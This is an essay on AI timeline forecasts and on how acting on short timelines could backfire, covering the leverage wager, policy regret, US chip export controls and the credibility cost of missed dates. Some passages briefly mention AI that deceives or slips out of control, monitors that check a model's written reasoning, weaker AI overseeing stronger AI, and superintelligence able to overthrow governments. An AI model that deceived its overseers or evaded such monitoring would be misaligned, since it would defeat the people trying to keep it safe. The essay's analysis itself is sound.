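# How acting on short AI timelines can backfire if AI arrives later

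## The case for acting as if AI is near, and what it means for it to backfire

A person's AI *timelines* are the probabilities they give to different arrival dates for *transformative AI*, which is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. Many people who work on AI risk plan as if transformative AI were only a few years away. Some expect it to arrive that soon. Others think an early arrival is fairly unlikely but plan for it anyway, because they believe their work would matter most if it happened.

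If transformative AI takes until 2040, people who planned for 2028 will have passed up other opportunities and may also have done some damage. A *short world* is a possible future in which transformative AI arrives within about three years, and a *long world* is one in which it takes ten years or more. Neither term covers the dates in between, which account for a good deal of the probability.

### A date and a distribution

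Most people asked for their AI timelines name a year, which leaves out nearly everything they believe about when AI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo is a useful example because he is probably the best-known advocate of short timelines and is unusually open about his numbers. He leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027.

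Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces Kokotajlo's spring 2026 forecast for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by that year. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance on either side.

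These numbers are consistent because the probability curve is lopsided. AI cannot arrive in the past, but it can be late by any number of years, so the probability rises steeply to a peak and then declines over decades. Ord divides the curve by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely of the four periods, but by Kokotajlo's figures, someone who planned only for it would still have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

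Ord's distribution has the same shape but is more spread out. It covers when AI will arrive that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. Ord therefore gives a short world about a 10% chance and a long world somewhat more than 50%. Kokotajlo, by comparison, put about a quarter of his probability on dates after January 2037 in his spring forecast.

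### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Forecasts have shortened since the spring, some of them by a lot. They are hard to compare because nearly everyone is forecasting a different thing. Ord likens *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), loosely AI that can do the full range of human mental work, to a cloud on a mountainside that is easy to see from the valley but hard to place once the mist begins.

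At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that earlier in 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within three to five years, and that by October he expected it within two to three.

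Other forecasters watch for the automation of AI research, since an AI that can improve AI might speed up everything else. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a hurried revision that Kokotajlo's group published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at almost everything before 2028, which is the threshold Kokotajlo used for his spring figures.

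The group was most influenced by an estimate from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of AI causing a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, makes a similarly strong forecast. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that if nobody slows down, he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Patel has also shortened his own timeline. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*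 (2026) he expects it by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the main dissenter in this group. He and Kokotajlo debated in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance of a runaway burst of AI self-improvement within about three years at more than 50%, while Erdil puts it at 10% to 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would be a long-timeline world.

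### Why it could still take longer

Suspicion of hype is a poor reason to expect AI to arrive late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had mostly underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly.

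One better reason is that civilisation can change well after powerful AI arrives. Todd notes that large effects on GDP and employment have yet to appear. Despite his new urgency, Patel thinks it "totally wrong" that a model like GPT-6 could simply automate white-collar work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he explains that current models lack some basic learning abilities. But the lag may not provide much extra time. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, mostly expects superhuman AI to exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy.

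The shortest forecasts also depend heavily on a feedback loop in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI, using existing chips, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence that this loop would run for long before fizzling out. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses what might stop it. Some of the most important past advances, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), pay off only at large scale, so automated researchers with small budgets for experiments could miss the next one. Useful data might run short. AI that excels in the laboratory might also disappoint outside it. Tom Davidson, one of the two researchers in that discussion, thinks neither of the last two problems would be enough to stop the loop.

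Kokotajlo's group forecasts what happens if nobody deliberately slows down, but in the same November post it calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies took that advice, transformative AI could arrive years later than forecast because the warnings worked.

Finally, these forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs was once 2027, but it had moved later by the time he and his colleagues were writing *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An AI meets this definition when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.) By August his median was November 2027. But the August forecast had long tails. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,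 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a 10% chance that even this milestone would come after a much later date: April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. The November evidence has presumably thinned those tails, but one report from METR probably hasn't removed them.

### The leverage wager

Suppose someone gives a short world only a 20% chance. The *leverage wager* is the argument that they should still act as if AI were near.

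It starts from arithmetic. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of an arrival date from the *leverage* of an effort, meaning how much good the effort does if that date turns out to be the true one. The expected value of an action multiplies the two and adds up the results over all the dates:

$$V(a) = \sum_t p(t)\,L(a,t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that transformative AI arrives at date $t$, and $L(a,t)$ is the leverage of action $a$ if it does. In a made-up example, a short world has a 20% chance and a long world 60%, and we ignore the dates in between. One project does 5 units of good in the short world and none in the long one. Another does 1 unit in the long world and none in the short one. The short-world project has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the long-world project 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The short-world project is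 better even though the long world is three times as likely, and it would stay better as long as its leverage was more than three times the other's.

Anyone who accepts expected-value reasoning accepts this much. The remaining premises are meant to show that leverage is higher in worlds where AI arrives soon. In *What timelines to act on*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney lists considerations on each side. One in favor is that these worlds are more neglected. If AI arrives in 2028, only people already working on the problem, or about to start, will have had a chance to help. By 2040, governments, universities and large donors will have had time to get involved. The first few hundred people on a problem can take the most valuable tasks, leaving less valuable ones for those who join later.

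Short worlds are also riskier, because AI that arrives early will probably improve very fast once it can do its own research. Developers hope to use weaker AI systems that they trust to watch and train stronger ones, but Forethought points out that this works less well when capabilities jump suddenly. Institutions also get less time to react. Delaney calls the resulting argument "firefighting", meaning that people should work where the danger is greatest. If the overall chance of catastrophe is low, most of it may come from the earliest arrival dates. For example, if the earliest quarter of dates carries a 30% risk and the rest carry 5%, two-thirds of all catastrophes fall in that earliest quarter. But leverage depends on how much risk a person can remove, and a very dangerous world could also be one where nothing helps.

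Another reason to act as if AI is near is that the near future is easier to predict. Someone planning for 2028 can assume roughly today's companies, today's technology and the same US president, but can assume very little about 2035. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. Someone who tries to prepare now for AI that arrives later may be solving the problems of a type of AI that nobody ends up building.

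Delaney adds that preparing for AI to arrive soon is more flexible, because someone who does so has time to change plans if it arrives late, while someone who prepares for a late arrival has no such time if it comes early. This favors doing urgent work first and slow work later, if time remains. Delaney acknowledges that the argument is weaker for some slow work, which can't be rushed at the end because it needs *serial time*, meaning calendar time that extra people or machines can't replace.

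The wager's conclusion is that worlds where AI arrives soon deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them. How much more is left open, and people would live quite differently under the mild and strong versions. Ord distinguishes hedging against early AI, which means shifting some effort towards that possibility, from betting on it. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more, but suspects, without being sure, that some people who already work on AI risk have gone past hedging and are betting.

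Delaney also gives reasons to plan for AI arriving later. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years than they do now. Some achievements, perhaps including certain international agreements, require many sequential steps or growth that compounds. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unreceptive to AI safety may prefer to plan for later administrations. The very best futures may be easier to reach if society has longer to prepare, although a later arrival also makes it more likely that an autocracy leads in AI.

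The fifth argument, "playing to your outs", takes its name from a card player's phrase for assuming that the cards you need will come, since otherwise you have already lost. If catastrophe is very likely overall, humanity may survive mostly in worlds where AI arrives late, and effort could do more there. This is the opposite conclusion from the firefighting argument. Both arguments favor working where effort could change the outcome, but they differ on how dangerous early AI is. Someone who thinks early AI is dangerous but manageable should focus on short timelines, while someone who thinks it is close to hopeless should focus on long ones. Two people who agree on when AI is likely to arrive could therefore still disagree about which timelines to focus on.

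Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines "a bit stronger" and tentatively suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which you think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's spring distribution and between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's, so the same rule implies urgent, short-term work for Kokotajlo and something more like a normal career plan for Ord. Delaney also thinks people should specialise, because staff at AI companies are well placed for very short timelines and high-school students for longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Forethought has estimated leverage date by date, and its results vary by the kind of work.

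### Opportunity cost, waste and backfire

If AI arrives later than expected, people may complain that they lost something by acting urgently. They could mean several things by this, and some of those losses are already counted in the case for acting as if AI is near.

A family hears that a hurricane may hit on Sunday and spends Saturday nailing boards over the windows, but the hurricane turns out to sea. They could have spent Saturday mending the leaking roof. The mended roof is the *opportunity cost*, the value of what the same effort could have achieved. They also bought a week's worth of fresh food, which rots. This is *waste*, spending that brings no benefit because the danger never came. And they cut down the healthy oak beside the house in case it fell on them, so they will have no shade for thirty years. This is *backfire*, an action that leaves them worse off than if they had not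 taken it.

None of this proves the family chose badly. With a one-in-three chance of a direct hit, the boards and the food were sensible, and perhaps even the tree felling was. A later harm is evidence of a bad decision only if the family could have foreseen it but failed to consider it.

Of waste, opportunity cost and backfire, only backfire gives a project a negative value in the long world. The made-up example above already accounts for the other two. The short-world project's score of zero in the long world reflects waste, and the comparison with the rival project covers opportunity cost. If the short-world project also did 1 unit of harm in the long world, its value would fall to 0.2 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, below the rival's 0.6. This modest harm reverses the answer because the long world is much more likely than the short one. A small enough harm or a likely enough short world would leave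 the answer unchanged.

Acting on short timelines might backfire through four harms if AI arrives later. The first is lost credibility, because people may stop listening to those who warned of AI by a certain year once that year has passed. The second is a race to build AI. A company or government that believes AI is near may become less cautious for fear that a competitor will get there first, and the people who spread that belief may have helped start the race they feared.

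Neglecting research and training that take years may only mean missing out on their benefits, though Ord thinks the field probably underrates such work. The neglect backfires when urgency breaks up something that already existed, as when a research group loses its senior people to short projects and nobody is left to teach the next intake. The last harm is burnout. Someone who works at a pace they can bear for two years, then finds that AI is still fifteen years away, may be unable to do useful work for the rest of that time.

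## Which urgent actions would be regretted

Acting urgently might mean rushing out a safety technique, lobbying for a law or telling a journalist that AI will take over by 2028. If transformative AI takes until 2040, only some of these actions will still look sensible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, tried to work out which in *Import AI 405*, a March 2025 issue of his newsletter. He had come to expect powerful AI soon, probably during the current presidential term, but he was nervous about recommending policies that made sense only if he was right.

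### Clark's two lists

Until then, Clark had recommended only what he calls "no regret" actions, which are worth taking whether AI comes early or late. He wanted outside organisations to measure and test AI systems, governments to track AI's effects on the economy, and leading AI companies to invest more in security. A team of outside testers set up in 2025 would still be useful in 2040, and would probably be better at testing by then.

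Clark also lists investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation, which fits less well. More chips and power make it easier to build powerful AI, so anyone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare might regret that investment no matter when AI arrives.

Clark thought these actions would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. He gave three examples of stronger measures that people might want in that case but regret if it arrived later.

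The first is extreme security. A company could guard its models so tightly that hackers and disloyal employees would have little chance of stealing them. If transformative AI arrives soon, this might keep it out of a hostile government's hands. But it would slow research and make life "extremely unpleasant and annoying" for staff. They might put up with that for two years, but after five the company might abandon the whole system. If security then went back to its old level, the company would have lost only money and research time. The policy would backfire if it also left people resisting ordinary precautions.

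Security appears on both of Clark's lists, so what matters is how far a company takes it. Clark also counts slower progress as a drawback, though some people who worry about AI risk would welcome it.

Another measure is mandatory testing before release. When Clark wrote, companies did this voluntarily. A law requiring outside testing could catch dangers in a model that its developer had missed or been too rushed to look for. If AI arrives later, though, the law would repeatedly delay new models, many of them harmless. Developers would then have good reason to campaign against it, and perhaps against any later law. Clark saw an early example of this in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models before the governor vetoed it.

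Clark's last example is publicising specific misuses of AI, perhaps with a demonstration. Showing politicians how AI could help with a cyberattack may be the fastest way to get their attention. But if the attacks never come, the people who gave the warning will look alarmist, and politicians may ignore them next time. A demonstration can also give someone the idea for an attack. That risk exists on any timeline, and nobody can make the attack secret again once it is public.

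### Mandatory testing since 2025

Mandatory testing now looks less likely to provoke a backlash than it did when Clark wrote. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Leading AI companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

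Congress is also considering three serious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator that evaluates advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally.

An industry that asks for a rule is less likely to oppose it later, although companies may change their minds once they see the details. A law that responds to harm people have already seen is also easier to defend in 2035 than one based on a forecast.

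The testing that already happens in the United States is more improvised. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes an arrangement that works like licensing even though the government has not published its framework. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the small federal division that assesses new AI systems has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. This may be good enough if AI arrives soon. If it arrives later, the valuable products of testing would be published methods, experienced staff and a clear legal basis, and secrecy makes it hard for others to build on the work.

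The state laws may cause less regret if AI arrives later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws are milder than mandatory testing, but a public record of incidents should be useful whenever transformative AI arrives.

Careful legislation might come too late if AI arrives soon. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not take effect until July 2028.

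### Two tests for an urgent action

Two questions help with actions that Clark did not discuss: can people undo it, and does whatever it produces keep its value?

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman suggest something similar in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They describe eight futures, which differ in whether AI progresses to superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI. They advise officials to pick the most likely future, then ask which policies would work in several of the eight, which ones the government could reverse, and which would do damage if the guess was wrong.

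Some safety techniques are designed for today's models, such as software that checks the reasoning a model writes out for signs of deception. This software may be worthless in ten years, because the AI of 2036 might not write out its reasoning. But a company can stop using it at any time, so the likely loss is wasted effort, and even then the people who built it will have learned something about catching deceptive AI. Ord's advice to be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world is therefore mostly about avoiding this waste. Such a technique could do lasting harm if a law required it by name and companies had to keep relying on it after it stopped working.

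A public campaign that names a year does worse on both tests. Its organisers can't take the date back, because opponents can quote it for decades, and the campaign loses much of its force once the year has passed. Any law it wins may last. But organisers could often make the same case by saying that AI might arrive within two years or might take twenty, and they would then lose less trust if it took twenty.

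### US chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and extended the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. The rules themselves are easy to change. In December 2025 President Trump said the government would license sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries.

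The effects of US chip export controls may be much harder to reverse. Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that by 2035 the controls may well have backfired, because they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. If so, officials knowingly took a risk, and a bad result in 2035 would not by itself show that they chose badly.

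The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* also argues that the value of the controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it is two or three years away, the controls could give the United States and its allies a strategic advantage. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably learn to make its own chips, and American companies will have lost revenue for nothing. China might also become less dependent on chips from Taiwan and so have less to lose from a war over the island, which would be by far the worst way for the controls to backfire.

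Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) argued in February for longer timelines, on the grounds that AI progress had stalled, and suggested that relaxing the controls might therefore make sense. That premise no longer holds, but it is still true that if superintelligence is far off, strict controls mainly give the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites an analysis that found China's chip-equipment industry more mature than had seemed plausible a few years earlier. It also reports that Huawei is building plants to produce 7-nanometre chips commercially, which are advanced but some generations behind the best. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that found the controls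 had helped China remove weak points in its supply chain.

It is hard to tell how much of this China would have done anyway. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022. Brookings notes that when Washington offered to sell China H200s, Beijing put conditions on imports to protect its push for self-reliance. Loosening the controls may therefore not remove Beijing's incentive to make its own chips, either because the incentive was always there or because the earlier controls convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American suppliers.

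Supporters of the controls think critics are measuring the wrong thing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about access to the computing power that advanced AI needs, and only secondarily about the chip industry. China could have a thriving chip industry and still have much less computing power than the United States. The controls may also make it easier for the United States to be cautious. Anthropic and others argue that the country can slow its own AI development only if something slows China's too.

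Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. One enforces strict controls on chips, smuggling and remote access, while the other lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
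|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Looser, transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

If US policy does not affect how quickly China expands production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in 2030 whether that expansion is quick or slow. But Ord worries that the controls speed up the expansion. If strict controls lead to quick growth and looser ones to slow growth, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under both policies, and strict controls only give the United States a larger lead in the years before. That earlier lead could matter enormously if transformative AI arrives in 2027 but hardly at all if it arrives in 2040.

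Rhodium's estimates stop at 2030, so they don't show what happens if AI arrives much later. Some supporters of the export controls doubt that China will catch up in chipmaking before 2035. If they're right, the controls would also help for most of the years between an early arrival of AI and a late one. But enforcement could fail sooner. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites reports of widespread smuggling and calls it outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint.

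### Does urgent work carry over to a long world?

Export controls may backfire more than most urgent actions would if AI arrives later. One reader of Ord's essay agreed that the arrival date is very uncertain but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. They put the chance of AI fully automating AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Their main reply to Ord was that work aimed at short timelines mostly transfers to long ones and generally does little damage if timelines turn out to be long, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones.

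This is plausible for a lot of technical work. A rushed test for deceptive AI from 2027 gives researchers in 2037 something to improve, while a ten-year research programme that is only two years in when AI arrives may have produced nothing useful. The reader also suspected that people think more clearly about problems they expect to face soon, because they have to be concrete.

Transfer raises the amount of harm a short-world project can do in the long world before its rival becomes the better choice. In the earlier made-up example, that threshold is two-thirds of a unit if the project does no good in the long world, and about 1.2 units if it does half a unit of good there.

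Delaney argues that it is easier to switch from plans for short timelines to plans for long ones than the other way around, so urgent work also has *option value*, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information.

But work that "mostly" transfers can still do net harm. Suppose nine urgent projects each do 0.2 units of good in the long world and a tenth does 5 units of harm. Nine of the ten projects transferred well, but together the ten leave the long world 3.2 units worse off. The harmful project is more likely to be a public campaign or a government policy than technical research, because people react to campaigns and policies, and their reactions continue after the campaign or policy ends.

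The option value of doing urgent work first also depends on people later switching to long-world work. Ord doubts that uncertainty about timelines will clear up until transformative AI is almost here. In 2030, transformative AI might still look three years away, and the same argument for doing urgent work first would still apply. Someone could put off long-world work for twenty years this way without ever making an obvious mistake. One remedy is to set aside a share of effort for long-world work now, particularly for projects that need too much serial time to start later.

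The reader who made the transfer argument was most sympathetic to a different objection. It builds on Delaney's point that the very best futures may be easier to reach if AI arrives late. The reader leaned against this objection but was very uncertain.

Another reader doubted that urgency does so little damage, and gave Anthropic as an example. This reader argued that companies think powerful AI could come soon, decide to get to the forefront to try to make it safe, and then push the forefront forward. A third reader replied that these companies exist to build AGI and would do so whatever justification they gave. That may be true of a company that is already running, but it is less convincing about the people deciding whether to found, fund or work at one.

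## How a missed date costs credibility

In 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk and governance, worried that efforts to warn the world about AI might have been "too successful too soon". Prominent AI scientists and company heads had signed public statements about the danger, and political leaders had promised to look into it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AI that could threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps more than 20 or 30, but press coverage made it sound close.

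He imagined how this might look in 2028. AI has brought large benefits and some harms, but nothing near a catastrophe. The politicians who talked about extinction are embarrassed. People remember the episode the way many remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that warned of economic and environmental collapse. But in this scenario the most dangerous period is just beginning, and advocates need those same politicians more than they did in 2023.

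One reader replied that even if transformative AI is 20 or 30 years away, AI will be doing very impressive things by 2033. People will sense that more is coming, the reader argued, so few will feel that anyone misled them in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument and thought it plausible or even likely.

Another reader answered that people can be impressed by AI without worrying about it. They will mostly find it useful, and the disasters they heard about won't have happened. Some will say that "doomers" cried wolf and held back something wonderful. Even visible harms might not help much, because anger about job losses or misinformation could limit how companies use AI while research on more powerful systems continues.

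A decade of impressive and mostly harmless AI could convince people that AI matters and also that the people who warned about extinction were wrong. The optimistic reply, that AI will seem important, doesn't address this loss of credibility.

### How much trust a miss should cost

Suppose an observer starts with 50% trust in each of two forecasts of when AI will match top human experts at almost everything. The short forecast gives a 27% chance that this happens by the end of 2028, which was Kokotajlo's figure in spring 2026. The long forecast gives 5%. Then 2028 ends without such AI.

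The short forecast had given that outcome a 73% chance and the long forecast 95%. By Bayes' rule, the observer's trust in the short forecast should now be:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.43$$

Trust falls only from 50% to 43% because the short forecast itself implied that AI would probably not arrive by then. If the observer had heard "AI is coming by 2028" and taken that to mean a 90% chance, the probability of no AI by then would be 0.10 instead of 0.73, and trust would fall to about 10%. The forecaster loses 7 points of trust with an observer who understood the forecast and about 40 with one who didn't, so most of the larger loss comes from misunderstanding the forecast.

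Ord explains in the Forethought essay how people often misunderstand forecast dates. Academics may hope that people will take a named year as a median, but most take it as the date from which they can complain that the predicted event hasn't happened. "Four years" sounds to almost everyone like "between three and five years", even when the forecaster also sees a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord adds that the forecaster's wider community may lose credibility too, including people who never gave a date.

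If the newest forecasts miss, less of the lost credibility would come from people misunderstanding them. In November 2026, Kokotajlo's group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will reach this level before 2028. If it doesn't, a well-informed observer comparing the group's forecast with the same rival forecast of 5% would lose trust in the group. That trust would fall to about 41% if the group's forecast was 35%, and to about 27% if it was 65%.

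Some company heads have taken a bigger risk with their credibility. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. A reader might take "almost certainly" to mean 95% and give equal trust to a rival forecast of 30%. If such AI hasn't arrived by 2030, that reader's trust in Amodei's forecast should fall from 50% to about 7%, even if the reader understood it correctly.

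It can also be hard to tell what a company has predicted. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of Anthropic's statements sound like a probability above 50%, but that the company's figure is unclear. It forecast that the prediction would be clearly false by the middle of 2027, but it was written before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic.

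None of these calculations covers how dangerous AI will be once it arrives. If 2028 passes without the predicted AI, that is evidence for later dates, but very little evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Someone who stops believing in the danger because the date was wrong is making a mistake, though an understandable one if the same people predicted both.

### When false alarms are worth it

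Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers' forecasts, thinks people are far too afraid of crying wolf. In an essay on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace compares the harm of a false alarm with the harm of losing the flock. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to prevent that loss. A shepherd who warns only when a wolf is likely will therefore warn far too rarely.

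A sensible warning about a danger with a 5% chance of happening will usually not come true, and that doesn't make the warning a mistake. Grace worries that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet because they believe they will get only one chance to raise the alarm.

One objection is that the shepherd and the neighbours have different stakes. A wolf attack may be a hundred times worse for the shepherd than the trouble of giving a warning, but only ten times worse for the neighbours than the trouble of getting out of bed. If the chance of a wolf is 5%, the shepherd should call for help and the neighbours should stay at home. By the twentieth false alarm, the neighbours may have stopped coming, leaving the shepherd without help when there is a wolf.

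People can stop responding to false alarms without being irrational. Grace's ratio leaves out part of the harm of a false alarm because it doesn't count the lower chance that people respond to the next one. If each false alarm puts off 5% of the neighbours who are still coming, about a third of them remain after twenty alarms and fewer than 1% after 99. That 5% is invented, and studies of real warnings give a better idea of how quickly people stop responding.

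The fable fits AI imperfectly, since a catastrophe would kill the neighbours too. But responding to a warning still hurts some people more than others. A politician who sponsors an unpopular law loses votes at the next election, and a company that delays a model loses customers now. They may reasonably want a higher probability of catastrophe before they act than a campaigner needs before speaking.

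Grace doesn't want to excuse every alarm that comes to nothing, because then an alarmist could keep raising them forever. She proposes recording people's predictions and scoring them.

### What a run of false alarms proves

Scott Alexander criticizes a related mistake in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A patient wants to take an experimental drug, and the doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe. The patient takes that dose and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

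The doctor warned that some dose would kill, that nobody knew which, and that each increase might reach it. Alexander thinks critics of AI regulation often reason like the patient. They say that safety advocates worried about models of one size, then ten times larger, then a hundred times larger, and that all of them turned out to be safe.

The more likely someone said an event was, the more trust they should lose when it doesn't happen. Alexander's example is the fear that sending Ukraine a new type of weapon would provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. Suppose one theory is that each new weapon carries a 2% risk of this, another is that it carries none, and we start out thinking the two theories equally likely. After three weapons and no nuclear attack, our trust in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had put the risk at 90% for each weapon, our trust in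 it should fall to about 0.1%.

Alexander also limits the argument to dangers that grow. A drug becomes more toxic as the dose rises, and AI becomes more powerful over time. The argument doesn't help someone who predicts before every election that the winners will become dictators, because the chance of dictatorship need not keep rising until it happens. Many sceptics would put AI catastrophe in the same group as the dictatorship, because they accept that AI will become powerful but deny that it will ever slip out of human control.

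Alexander's argument is a good defense of people who said "this model might be dangerous, so test it", but a much weaker one of someone who said "AI will take over by 2028".

More of the past warnings about AI were cautious than critics suggest. In early 2025 one writer searched for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, partly by asking for examples on social media. None of the replies met the writer's admittedly high standard. People who made accusations of crying wolf mostly cited calls for regulation, such as the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which gave no date for a disaster. The search was informal, and fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them sympathetic to AI safety. But the result suggests that people can get a reputation for failed predictions without having made any.

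### The promises of early AI research

AI researchers have lost credibility before, though over promises rather than warnings. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

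Funders lost patience well before those twenty years were up. In 1966 a US government committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most federal funding for it ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had delivered the major impact its researchers had promised. Britain then cut its support for AI at most universities. The US Defense Department's research agency also reduced its AI funding in the 1970s.

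Missed promises were only part of the reason for the cuts. Congress had told the Defense Department to fund only research with a clear military purpose, which would have hurt AI regardless of what its researchers promised. The cuts also came about a decade before Simon's 1985 deadline, because funders could already see that progress was slow. Predicting a distant date does little to protect credibility if progress seems slow in the meantime.

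Funding returned in the early 1980s, when Japan announced an ambitious computing programme and Britain and the United States feared falling behind. By then AI research had lost most of a decade. A field can recover from that, but a ten-year loss of trust would be more serious if it covered the years just before and during the arrival of transformative AI.

### What *AI 2027* claimed and what people heard

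*AI 2027* is the clearest modern case of a forecast for a specific year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented the scenario as their best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They also said it was one of many possible futures, and noted in a footnote that their median dates were somewhat later than 2027.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By the time they published in April 2025, it was only the single most likely year. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. He thought it was useful to work through a specific future even if that future was unlikely.

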